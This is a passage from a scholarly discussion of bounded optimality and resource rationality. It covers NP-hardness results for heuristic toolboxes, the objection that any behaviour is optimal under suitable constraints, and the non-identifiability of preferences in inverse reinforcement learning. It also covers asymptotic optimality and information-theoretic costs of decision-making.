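There are very many toolboxes to search. With ten cues and two actions, even a single ten-cue tree can be set up in about 7.6 trillion ways, counting the order of the cues, whether each has to be present or absent, and the action attached to each. Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best of a trillion sequences of rules without trying them all, so a large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hard. But Rich and colleagues prove that toolboxes allow no such shortcut in general if P is not equal to NP. Their proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, which amounts to asking whether a town can place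 k fire stations so that every district has one or borders on a district that has one. They translate any such town into an environment, so that any fast way of finding toolboxes would also give a fast way of placing fire stations.

They establish that finding an adequate toolbox is NP-hard

- for any fixed minimum above zero, a result that Otworowska and colleagues proved first
- even with a guarantee that an adequate toolbox exists
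- even if the toolbox holds only one tree, or if there are only two actions
- even if the environment changes by a single event, situation or action at a time, and the agent starts with a toolbox adapted to the previous environment.

The result about gradual change matters most for evolution, which has had a long time and has mostly dealt with small changes. The proof shows that a fast way of re-adapting after each small change would also solve the original problem quickly, because one could build up any environment piece by piece and re-adapt at every step. A small change in the environment can require an agent to rebuild the whole toolbox, and a process of small successive improvements can get stuck far below an adequate level.

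Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, extend the argument to resource-rational minds, which they define as minds whose actions reach a minimum average quality and whose use of resources stays below a maximum. If P is not equal to NP, no tractable process can find such a mind in every environment. Minds made entirely of specialised modules are equally hard to find. Classically rational minds are easy to find, because a short program that lists every combination of actions and situations and picks the action with the highest value is enough. Such a mind would be easy to evolve, but it would take impossibly long to decide anything. Lieder and Griffiths's reply therefore moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without making it easier. Gigerenzer's approach does the same, so intractability gives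 no reason to prefer the toolbox to optimisation.

Rich and colleagues argue that these proofs apply to evolution even though it works by chance. They rely on a second widely held conjecture, P = BPP, which implies that random choices do not make intractable problems of this kind tractable. They also reject plain luck as an explanation. Someone who finds a well-adapted mind should look for whatever made it likely, just as someone who sees a coin land tails a hundred times in a row should look for a bias in the coin.

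### What the proofs leave open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so the theorems rule out a process that succeeds in every environment the model allows. Evolution had to succeed only in the environments that actually arose. The philosopher Richard Samuels has complained that almost every interesting problem about the mind is intractable in this worst-case sense. Rich and colleagues accept that the hard cases may never come up in practice, and want researchers to find out which features of the real world rule them out. Their results are compatible with people having excellent toolboxes, but show that "evolution found it" is an incomplete explanation until someone identifies those features.

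The result for "any fixed minimum above zero" is also less damaging than it sounds. If there are two actions and exactly one is satisfactory in each situation, always taking the action that is satisfactory more often succeeds at least half the time, so a minimum of 0.5 is easy to reach. Low minimums can be hard to reach only when there are more than two actions or when some situations have no satisfactory action. The proofs also cover fast-and-frugal trees, and tallying is one of the few well-known heuristics that cannot be written as one. Rich and colleagues expect adaptation to be even harder with less restricted heuristics.

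Lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" does not by itself make a problem tractable, and this includes the problem of interpreting evidence. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows how its evidence came about and must choose an action based on it. If no action is best in every state of the world, no tractable method always makes the ideal choice, assuming that P differs from a larger class called PP. Liu then asks only for a guaranteed fraction of the best expected payoff. Suppose a dry morning without an umbrella is worth 5 units to Anna, a wet one without it 3, and any morning with it 4. By always carrying the umbrella, she gets at least 4/5 of the best possible payoff whatever the weather. If P is not equal to NP, no fast deterministic method guarantees more than 4/5 after every possible piece of evidence, for every way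 the evidence might arise. If the number of possible signals is limited and the method may occasionally fail, a tractable method based on random sampling can get as close to the best payoff as one likes, short of matching it exactly.

Liu's theorems are about the ideal agent's choice, so they do not apply directly to the bounded optimum, which is defined for a machine of a given speed. But they count against the assumption that satisficing is automatically easier than optimising.

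### The best chess program in eight megabytes

Russell and Subramanian's chess computer shows that finding a best program can be much harder than proving that one exists. Its eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and the proof that one of them is best does not identify it. If a computer had tested a billion programs a second since the Big Bang, the number tested would have only 27 digits. Someone who happened to have the best program could not recognise it either, because its games would not show whether an untested program was stronger.

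A program that meets a standard can therefore exist without anyone knowing how to find it. No program on this computer can play as the ideal agent would, but some program is boundedly optimal, so the machine can meet that standard. But nobody knows how to find that program, and an engineer told to write it has little more to go on than one told to write the ideal player. For the mail sorter, by contrast, a modest calculation is enough to find the best sequence of networks.

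An engineer can test which of two programs scores higher, but cannot directly tell how much better a program could get. A satisficing standard is easier to check because someone has already chosen the threshold. If the threshold is at least half the points against grandmasters, for example, anyone can find out whether a program meets it by having it play enough games.

### Adequacy as a definition of correct behaviour

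*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests, among other things, a formal satisficing criterion for AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and decide for themselves which tools to use. Nobody specifies these agents' behaviour in advance, so engineers cannot call an agent correct just because it gives the right output for each input. Under the satisficing criterion, an agent is correct if its results exceed a threshold, given the resources it had.

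Suppose a company tells an agent to restore a failed web service within ten minutes for less than $50. An agent that takes nine minutes and spends $45 has behaved correctly, even if another program could have done it in two minutes for $5. The paper contrasts this satisficing criterion with regret, V* − V^π, which is the value an optimal policy with full information achieves minus the value the agent's policy achieves. Regret therefore compares the agent with an ideal it may have had no means of reaching. The paper accepts both criteria, along with limits on the states an agent may ever enter, and lists the formal theory of satisficing correctness as future work.

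Setting a sensible threshold for what counts as correct "given the resources" requires a rough idea of what an agent with those resources can achieve. Suppose a company requires its agent to restore a service within ten minutes. If no program with the agent's tools could have done so, it would be unfair to call the agent incorrect for taking twelve. If every competing program takes one minute, nine minutes is a poor result even though it meets the company's threshold. The company can get a rough idea of what is achievable by testing existing programs, without finding the best one. But it still has to decide what counts as part of the agent's resources, and a theorist of bounded optimality has to make the same decision before writing down L(M).

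## The objection that any behaviour is optimal under some constraints

Anyone free to choose L(M) (the set of programs a machine can run), the utility function or the penalty for computation can make any program boundedly optimal. The objection is that for every program l and every environment, there is some combination of machine, utility function and penalty under which no available program scores higher than l. Saying that an agent is optimal under some constraints therefore tells us nothing about it.

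### Three ways to make any program optimal

Changing any one of the three is enough, so there are three short proofs.

The first way to make a program l optimal is to change the machine M. If we replace M with a machine that can run only l, perhaps because someone has burned l into its memory, then l is optimal however badly it scores, because no other program is available. The machine need not look contrived. In Russell and Subramanian's example with three decision rules, running r₁ alone scores 0.16 and the bounded optimum is 0.25. If the machine overheats after four seconds of work, r₁ is the only rule it can finish, and the bounded optimum is 0.16.

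The second proof keeps the machine fixed and changes the utility function. The new function assigns 1 to any history in which the agent does what l would do at every step, and 0 to every other history. l is then optimal because it scores 1, the maximum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that the person values an apple more than an orange, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases explains it equally well. A utility function that gives every history the same score also makes l optimal, along with every other program.

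The third proof changes the costs and keeps the machine and the utility function fixed. In Icard's equation, a program's value is V(π) = U(π) − C(π). Suppose that U always lies between 0 and 1, and let C(l) = 0 and C(π) = 2 for every other program π. Then l's value is at least 0 and every other program's value is at most −1, so l is optimal.

Nobody would propose that cost function, but a reasonable one can make almost as many behaviours optimal. One example is the cost of time for the agent that chooses between two buttons after imagining the outcome some number of times. Three samples per decision are best if pressing a button takes between 39 and 95 times as long as imagining an outcome, five between 95 and 175, and seven between 175 and 279. Any odd number k from 3 upwards is best when the ratio lies between k(3k + 4) and (k + 2)(3k + 10). A psychologist who sees an agent take seven samples,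 and has no independent measure of how long a sample takes, can therefore always find a speed that makes seven optimal.

Even numbers of samples are the exception, because each takes longer than the odd number below it without being more accurate. An agent that always took two samples would therefore refute the model, and being refutable is a strength. But the psychologist could still save the model by supposing that samples come in pairs.

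None of this contradicts Russell and Subramanian's theorems, which hold for constraints fixed in advance. Under fixed constraints, most programs are not optimal. The three proofs show only that every program is optimal under some constraints, and the philosopher Fleig-Goldstein accepts that the same is true of every agent. Bounded optimality can therefore serve as a standard for judging an agent only after someone has settled the machine, the utility function and the costs on grounds other than the agent's own behaviour.

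### Which features the description keeps

Goodman argued that calling two things similar is empty until someone specifies in what respects. Calling an agent "optimal within its limits" is likewise empty until someone lists the limits, which means choosing which features of the real agent to include in the description.

Anna's umbrella shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose she must form a belief from the weather data before deciding, and ten minutes of reading would lower her utility by 0.1 units. She glances at the data, leaves the umbrella behind and has an expected loss of 1.4.

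| Features of Anna that the description keeps | Smallest expected loss available | How much more Anna loses |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| the time she needs to read the data | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| that time, and her habit of only glancing | 1.4 | 0 |

Each feature of Anna added to the description can only remove options, so the best available score may fall but never rises. The standard is the ideal agent if the description includes none of her features, and Anna as she is if it includes all of them, in which case she meets it perfectly. An observer who wants to excuse her can always add another feature.

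This looks much like the similarity problem, though part of that problem has gone. People who compare Anna with the ideal agent have to choose which respects matter and how much weight to give each, and the utility function now supplies the weights. Claims about limits are also easier to test than claims about importance, since experiments can establish whether Anna could read the data in five minutes but not whether coherence matters more than speed. However, no experiment settles whether a limit she really has, such as the habit, belongs in the description.

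### Four critics and their answers

Several researchers raised versions of this objection in commentaries printed with Lieder and Griffiths's 2020 article. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus put it most bluntly. They wrote that, taken to its extreme, the claim that human thinking is optimal given its constraints is meaningless, since "whatever the brain does is constrained by whatever the architecture is". By the same reasoning, a machine that can run only one program is optimal whatever that program does.

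Davis and Marcus also considered a more specific version of the claim, in which the constraints are limits on memory, information and computing power. They thought this version was meaningful but mostly false. Their counterexamples include parachutists who forgot to pull their ripcords. Memory tricks such as the method of loci, in which a person imagines placing items along a familiar route, let ordinary people remember far more than usual, so neurons can't set the usual limit. Limits on capacity also don't explain why people recognise hundreds of faces from high school but forget a ten-digit passport number, or where they parked three hours ago.

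Lieder and Griffiths replied that occasional failures prove little about a mechanism that does well on average. They agreed that limited capacity alone does not explain the memory failures. They suggested that human memory may be adapted to problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, and may be worse at remembering ten-digit numbers as a result.

This suggestion fits the faces and the passport number, but it fits the lost car less well, since finding a parked car is a form of navigation. More importantly, it lets the modeller adjust the environment too. If the modeller can choose an environment in which l's actions lead to good results and all other actions lead to bad ones, l is optimal on any machine that can run it, even with an ordinary utility function. An appeal to the ancestral environment therefore needs evidence about that environment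 that is independent of the failures it is meant to explain.

Dobromir Rahnev, a psychologist, criticised the procedure of resource-rational analysis. A researcher who follows its five steps tries one set of constraints after another until one fits the data, and in most experiments it is not hard to find a set that makes behaviour look nearly rational. Rahnev's example is that people underuse probabilities they have been told. Suppose someone will pay no more than €70 for a ticket with a stated 90% chance of winning €100. This person might perceive the 90% as 70% and then decide perfectly, or perceive it as 80% and then apply a poor rule that loses another €10. Both accounts fit the same offer, but only on the first is the person optimal given a limit on perception.

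Rahnev concluded that claiming people are rational requires models fully specified in advance, and that very few papers have them. Rahnev did not reject the method, though. Someone running 1,000 metres jogs instead of sprinting, and measuring how fast their muscles tire would help explain their pace even if it is not the best possible one.

Lieder and Griffiths accepted nearly all of this. They agreed that their method's successes can show that the assumption of optimality is useful, but not that it is true. Their instructions allow a researcher to stop while people still fall well short of the model, if the researcher has made a reasonable attempt to get the constraints right from the available evidence. A researcher can therefore conclude that people are not resource-rational, but one who dislikes that conclusion is free to revise the constraints and try again. This freedom does not harm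 the search for mechanisms, but it weakens resource rationality as a standard for judging people.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) object in *The importance of constraints on constraints* that nothing limits what counts as a constraint. A model of decision-making may assume that people save time, a model of reasoning that they limit the number of variables, and a model of language that they save effort in communicating. Such models have little in common, which defeats the aim of a unified explanation. They also invite overfitting and "just-so" stories, in which the theorist makes up whatever limit fits the data. Bates and colleagues would rather use the same kind of constraint in every model, a limit on how much information a system can carry.

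Lieder and Griffiths replied that minds really do have different kinds of limits, since being short of time is different from being short of working memory. This seems correct, and variety is not a fault in itself. They also denied that researchers can assume any constraint they like, because the method requires them to ground their assumed constraints in evidence or test them. This requirement excludes very little if the test is only whether the model fits the behaviour that suggested the limit. A real test would be to estimate a memory limit from one task and check whether it predicts behaviour in another.

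Dimov (2020), in *Uncovering cognitive constraints is the bottleneck in resource-rational analysis*, explains why real tests are scarce. Even the simplest behaviour involves most of the mind, so an experiment on memory also measures attention, perception and the time it takes to press a key. Allen Newell, a founder of cognitive science, argued in 1990 that psychologists can separate these only by building a model of the whole mind and refining it against many tasks at once. Progress has been slow. Dimov observes that many successful resource-rational models hardly depend on the mind's particular capacities. Those models come close to Anderson's older rational analysis.

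Dimov also proposes running the method backwards, by assuming that people are optimal and asking which limits would make their observed procedures the best ones. This would narrow down what the limits might be. Lieder and Griffiths welcomed the idea, pointing out that poor performance may come from a bad strategy, limited resources or both, and that assuming optimality removes the ambiguity. It does so by ruling out bad strategies from the start. A psychologist can fairly assume this to get a first estimate of someone's memory span, if they will check the estimate on other tasks. But using the estimate to show that the original strategy was optimal would be circular.

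### The same gap in a theory of reading

The study of reading offers an actual case in which a theory's adjustable part could absorb any result. According to surprisal theory, a word takes more effort to process the less predictable it is. Its difficulty is

difficulty = a × (−log of the word's probability in context) + b,

where a is a positive constant, b depends only on the words so far, and the probability comes from a language model, which may be any system that assigns probabilities to the next word. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that under mild conditions some language model makes this equation true of any pattern of difficulty whatever. The recipe is to give each word a probability proportional to e^(−difficulty). If only two words can come next, with difficulties of 1 and 3, their probabilities come out at 0.881 and 0.119.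 The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.127 and 2.127, and adding 0.873 to each gives back 1 and 3.

Researchers avoided the problem for years by assuming that the right model is the one that best predicts ordinary text, which they could build without looking at reading times. Then Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models fit reading times better only up to a point, beyond which models that predict text better fit reading times worse. A defender of the theory can answer that readers would predict text ideally if they could, but have limited resources. Cotterell accepts that answer if the defender lists the limits and supports them independently. Otherwise, the defender can attribute any departure from ideal prediction to some limit after the fact, and the theory is as empty as before.

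Cotterell compares this objection with a complaint about "survival of the fittest", which explains nothing if "the fittest" just means those that survive and reproduce. Philosophers of biology answered that complaint by treating fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce that comes from an organism's build and behaviour in its environment, so a fit organism can be unlucky and leave no offspring. Similarly, a resource limit has to be independent of the behaviour it explains.

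### Why behaviour does not separate goals from flaws

A more general form of the problem appears in research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what a computer could learn without that assumption.

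Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and limitations. The person's behaviour, or policy, is a rule π that gives an action for every situation, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. To make the computer's task as easy as possible, they assume that it is given all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

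Even if the computer knows the person's full policy π, any reward function is compatible with it, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π whatever the reward. Watching the person in more environments does not help, since π already specifies what they would do there. Acting on the wrong reward function can also lead to a large loss. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the computer adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

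One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants the money and expects to win, given the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him take the pot, and expects to lose, given his manner. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible in both cases given what she believes.

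### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. They argue in three parts that choosing the simplest hypothesis does not single out the right pair.

The first part concerns absurd pairs, of which they construct three.

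| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| produces π whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other |

The planner in the first row can do only one thing, like the machine that can run only l. The second row works like the utility function that rewards only what l does. The pairs in all three rows take only a few more symbols to write down than π itself. No compatible pair can be much simpler than π, because applying p to R gives π. The absurd pairs are therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

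The second part uses the opposite of a planner p, written −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, and the two pairs are about equally simple. A preference for simplicity therefore does not help distinguish someone who pursues something fairly well from someone who tries to avoid it and fails to the same extent.

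Third, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, and argue informally, that the pair most of us would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify people's biases in detail, for example why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also differ between cultures, between people, and in one person from one occasion to the next, so π alone does not seem to contain them.

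All three parts depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which simple operations such as reversing a sign take little space, though they admit that the term has no settled definition. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference. The planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as π itself, and similar constructions work for the other two pairs if planners can inspect the code that computes the reward.

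### Replies

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated too, so the complexity of a reasonable pair does not show that it is more complicated than π. Suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour is a million bits long. That description might state the person's goals and then their imperfect way of pursuing them, in which case the reasonable pair would also need only about a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove nothing that rules this out. But the absurd pairs would then be only slightly longer, and which pair was shortest could depend on the choice of language. The pair with both signs reversed would also be about as short, so the second part of the argument holds even if the conjecture is false.

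One might also object that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and absurd splits are possible there too, such as a law that lists everything that happens, yet simplicity seems to serve physicists well. The comparison has some force, but physicists can test many proposed laws by predicting new observations. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, no observation of the person's behaviour can distinguish the compatible pairs, because they all agree about everything the person would ever do. They disagree only about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, which a computer needs to know if it is supposed to help the person.

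Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that resource rationality "may avoid" the problem, which a preference for simplicity does not. A computer would expect people to make good use of limited time and memory, so it could learn from failed plans and give more weight to decisions that people reach after long thought. The suggestion is promising, but limits on computation are not enough. Finding the worst option usually takes as long as finding the best, so a preference for fast planners does not by itself exclude one that pursues the opposite of the person's goals. The assumption that people use their resources well does exclude such a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered this approach. They thought it extremely difficult in practice, and objected that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

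They conclude that the computer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as approximately rational, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, because we often agree about what other people want and when they make mistakes.

Later mathematical work starts from such an assumption. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) fixes a behavioural model, which is a function f from reward functions to policies, and then asks which reward functions produce the same policy. If the true reward function is R*, a learner can narrow the candidates to those R with f(R) = f(R*), but no further. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to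 learners with some prior knowledge of the true reward function, and finds that the results stay largely the same. Once f is fixed, how much behaviour reveals about goals is a mathematical question with a definite answer, much as the question of which program is best has a definite answer once the machine is fixed, but f itself has to be chosen on other grounds.

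## Ways of fixing the constraints before judging the agent

An engineer can usually find out a machine's limits without watching it run. The manufacturer publishes the processor speed and memory size, so nobody can accuse the engineer of inventing them to excuse a bad program. But even when the limits are correct, a verdict on a program may not hold after a modest change in the hardware, because that change can alter which program is best.

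### The same rules on a faster machine

In Russell and Subramanian's example with three decision rules, the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds. Suppose the machine runs twice as fast and the distribution of the deadline stays the same. r₃ now takes 3.5 seconds instead of 7, so it finishes in time with probability 0.65 and is worth 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. r₂ takes 2.5 seconds and is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

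| Program | Value on the original machine | Value at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ alone | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r₂ alone | 0.25 (best) | 0.375 |
| r₃ alone | 0.21 | 0.455 (best) |
| r₁, then r₃ | 0.21 | 0.455 (best) |
| r₁, then r₂, then r₃ | 0.25 (best) | 0.435 |

The two programs in the table that were optimal on the original machine score higher on the second, but neither is optimal there. An agent that runs only r₂ has a shortfall (the bounded optimum minus its own score) of zero on the first machine and 0.08 on the second. Even without a doubling of speed, r₃ matches r₂ once the machine is 1.2 times as fast, so someone who misjudged the speed by a quarter could judge an optimal agent suboptimal, or the reverse.

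In one sense the standard should depend on the machine's speed, since fast and slow machines need different programs. But this dependence is inconvenient for anyone who does not know the exact speed, or who wants a result that will still hold on later hardware.

### Allowing for a constant factor

Computer scientists already ignore constant factors when they compare ordinary algorithms. A sorting method whose number of steps grows as n log n counts as a real advance on one that needs n² steps, whereas a trick that merely speeds up each step does not. Russell and Subramanian bring the same tolerance to agents. They write kM for the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory. A program l is then asymptotically bounded optimal, on the average-case definition, if there is some number k such that

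V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run.

Only l gets the faster machine. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine rather than give l more time, which would make no sense because these programs control how long they run. A worst-case version compares the programs' lowest scores in environments of a given complexity and ignores environments that are too simple.

On this definition, r₃ alone passes easily, since it needs a machine only 9% faster to match the original optimum of 0.25. r₁ alone fails, because even an instant answer from r₁ is worth only 0.2. The weaker standard therefore still rejects some programs, but it accepts r₃ even though r₃ is slightly too slow.

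The exact speed can still matter. On a machine 2.5 times as fast as the original, the best score is 0.504. r₂ alone scores at most 0.5, so it passes on the original machine but fails on this one. Russell and Subramanian suggest that designs should be stable across a wide range of speeds if the machine is neither so small that slight changes alter the best program, nor so powerful that it can compute the ideal choice. The agent here has only three rules, so it is near the small extreme.

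They also construct a universal program, which passes regardless of how utility depends on time. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. With the three rules, nothing finishes in 1 second, r₁ is the best choice for 2 and for 4 seconds, and r₃ is the best for 8. The universal program therefore runs r₁ twice and then r₃. On the original machine, r₃ would finish after 11 seconds, which is too late, and the program is worth only 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, it has r₁'s answer after half a second and r₃'s after 2.75 seconds. One of the optimal programs on the original machine, r₁ followed by r₂, has an answer worth 0.2 after 2 seconds and one worth 0.5 after 7, so the universal program on the faster machine is ahead or level at every moment.

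The factor of four comes from doubling the deadlines. Suppose a rival acts at time t. The next deadline in the series comes before 2t, and the program for that deadline does at least as well as the rival. All the programs up to and including that one take less than 4t in total, so a machine four times as fast finishes them by time t. If the component programs are only asymptotically optimal, the universal program needs four times the largest speedup required by any of them.

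The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, it can stop then. If each second of delay makes an answer less valuable, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, and it stops at the first answer that meets that level. This is satisficing, used within a program that meets a standard of optimality.

None of this helps when machines differ in something other than speed or memory. If the machine cannot run r₃, r₂ alone remains optimal however fast the machine gets, but if it can, r₂ is permanently outperformed once the machine is fast enough. A machine that can run only one program still runs only that program when it is four times as fast. Someone still has to specify which programs belong in L(M) and, for a trained model, whether the weights are part of the machine.

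The definition also sets no upper limit on k. Russell and Subramanian say that they would be happy with a program that passes "unless k were enormous". But their chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long would find the right move in time on a machine 10⁵⁰ times faster, so it satisfies the definition taken literally. To exclude it, somebody has to choose a largest acceptable k. This is a tolerance, like the one needed to decide whether a degree of belief of 0.69 is close enough to 0.70, though k is a hardware speedup, whose cost an engineer can estimate.

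### Measuring time, memory and energy

The human mind's limits aren't specified in advance, so psychologists have to measure them. The most convincing measurements show whether people perform badly because they use a poor procedure or because the task overloads a good one. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, the psychologists Vikranth Bejjanki and Richard Aslin give an example from childhood. In many experiments, children under about eight to twelve combine what they see with what they have already learned much less well than adults do. They might lack the right method, or the tasks might be too complicated for them. Bejjanki and colleagues simplified the task and found that six- and seven-year-olds then combined the information as well as adults, in a statistically optimal way. This supports the second explanation, and the researchers did not have to guess the size of any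 limit.

A limit measured on one task may not carry over to another. The philosophers Julia Haas and Colin Klein, who also commented on the article, point out that remembering a three-digit number and doing simple mental arithmetic are each easy, but doing both at once is hard. The memory available for a task depends on what else the mind is doing. A psychologist who tests each task separately will overestimate the capacity people have when the tasks compete.

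Small measurement errors do less harm if the psychologist reports how far an agent falls short of optimal instead of whether it is optimal. For the agent that imagines outcomes before pressing one of two buttons, five samples are best when pressing a button takes between 95 and 175 times as long as imagining an outcome. If the true ratio is 90, three samples are best, so an agent that takes five is not optimal. But it loses only about 0.1% of its successes, and hardly anyone would call it irrational for that.

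Even a perfect measurement of a resource doesn't show how much utility the agent loses by using it. In the two-button task, the agent could have spent the time earning rewards, so the task determines what time is worth. It doesn't determine the worth of the energy used by a brain cell or of a place in working memory, so a researcher who has measured these still has to decide what they are worth or treat them as fixed limits.

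### Putting a price on information

Information theory offers a measure of effort that requires no knowledge of how the mind works. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, describe the general approach. The agent has a prior q, which gives the probabilities of its actions by default, and a policy π, which gives the probabilities with which it will act after thinking. Moving from one to the other takes an amount of information processing I. The modeller can put a cap Ī on that amount,

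maximise expected utility subject to I(π, q) < Ī,

or charge a price λ for each unit of it,

maximise expected utility − λ·I(π, q).

A common choice for I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of π(a)·log₂(π(a)/q(a)). It is zero when the agent's policy π matches its default q, and it grows as π moves away from q.

Suppose Anna expects to lose 1 unit of utility if she carries her umbrella and 1.4 if she leaves it behind. Her default is to toss a coin, and each bit of information processing lowers her utility by 0.2. If she tosses the coin, she loses 1.2 on average. If she always carries the umbrella, she loses 1, but departing that far from the coin toss takes one bit, so her total loss is also 1.2. Her best policy is to carry the umbrella on 80% of such mornings, which loses 1.08 on average and takes 0.28 bits, for a total loss of 1.14. In general, the best policy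 makes each action's probability proportional to q(a) × 2^(u(a)/λ), where q(a) is the action's default probability, u(a) is its expected utility, and λ is the utility lost per bit.

A cap of 0.28 bits would also lead Anna to carry the umbrella 80% of the time, so we cannot tell from her behaviour on these mornings whether she faces a cap or a price. The two predict different behaviour when the stakes change. On the day of a job interview, getting wet is worse, and leaving the umbrella might be 0.8 units worse than carrying it, rather than 0.4. Under the cap, she would still carry it with a probability of 80%. Under the price, she does best to process 0.68 bits and carry it with a probability of 94%. The neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford stress this difference in their commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, who reply that a cap can be written as a special case of their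 cost equation. They are right about the algebra, but psychologists still have to find out which one people face. People match probabilities less when more money is at stake, which fits a price better than a fixed cap.

The modeller also has to choose a prior, which Evans and colleagues allow to represent a bias, a rule of thumb or an average of past decisions. Suppose Anna has carried her umbrella on only 20% of mornings, and the modeller uses that as her prior. With the original stakes and the same penalty for diverging from the prior, her best policy is now to carry it half the time. If she has never carried it, the prior gives carrying a probability of zero. Any policy that includes carrying it then diverges infinitely from the prior, so her best policy is never to carry it. In both cases, a number that looks technical has made her habit of leaving the umbrella behind part of the description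 of her limits. A psychologist has good reason to use such a prior to predict what Anna will do, but anyone who used it to judge her would be comparing her with her own past behaviour.

### One measure for every task

Bates and colleagues want every model to use the same limit on information. They treat visual memory as a channel through which people send messages to their future selves. The channel's capacity is the mutual information between the image that goes in and the image that comes out, which roughly measures how well one could reconstruct the first from the second. A person with high capacity remembers a picture's fine details, while a person with low capacity might remember only that it showed a boy eating an apple.

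Rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to design data compression systems, gives the best possible performance at any given capacity. Suppose someone sees a long row of dots, each equally likely to be black or white, and can retain half a bit per dot. If they memorise every other dot and guess the rest, they will get about 25% of the dots wrong. A better code retains a little about every dot, but no code can bring the error rate below 11%. Bates and colleagues apply the same idea to action. A chess player cannot store the best move for every position, so they store something compressed, such as the advice to control the centre of the board.

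The main advantage of this approach is that the 11% holds for every possible mechanism, so nobody has to list the programs that a brain can run. But codes that get close to 11% have to process long stretches of dots together, which takes a lot of calculation that the theory does not account for. Lieder and Griffiths make a similar point in their reply. They agree that capacity could be a common language for limits on what the mind can represent, but say that some limits concern how much computing it can do with a representation.

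Even with a common language, some choices would remain open. Ma and Woodford note that some models limit the number of different signals a system can send, while others limit the rate at which it sends them. In some models the system has to economise on mutual information, and in others the objective is to maximise it.

Evans and colleagues show that the choice of measure can also depend on the kind of action. They analyzed data from an experiment in which groups of four played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 40 tokens and could put any number into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 of a token for each one contributed. A player who wanted the most tokens would contribute nothing. Contributions did fall over time, but slowly, and Evans and colleagues found that the great majority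 of changes from one round to the next were smaller than five tokens.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence can't capture this stickiness because it ignores how near one action is to another. Evans and colleagues suggest using the Wasserstein distance instead. It measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the prior into the policy, so moving probability from 20 tokens to 19 adds far less to the distance than moving it from 20 to 0.

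A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a player gave 20 tokens in the last round, the modeller uses that as the prior, and we consider only the gain from the current round. The player gains 0.6 tokens for each token held back.

| Measure of the departure from 20 tokens | Best response for the player |
|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, with a small equal prior for every other contribution | if the contribution changes, 0 is the most likely new value |
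| Wasserstein, using the distance in tokens | give 0 if λ is below 0.6, and stay at 20 if it is above |
| Wasserstein, using the squared distance | hold back 0.3/λ more tokens, which is 5 if λ is 0.06 |

The same player facing the same game should leap, stay put or edge downwards, depending on the formula used. Only the last row gives the small steps that people took, and even that row misses that people raised their contributions about as often as they lowered them. Evans and colleagues also allow the modeller to lengthen particular distances, for example between a positive action and a negative one, to represent a larger mental shift. These options are reasonable for building a realistic simulation of a market, which is the kind of use they intend. But they chose the measure with the players' behaviour in mind, so it cannot serve as an independent standard for judging those players.

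### Whether thinking needs a cost of its own

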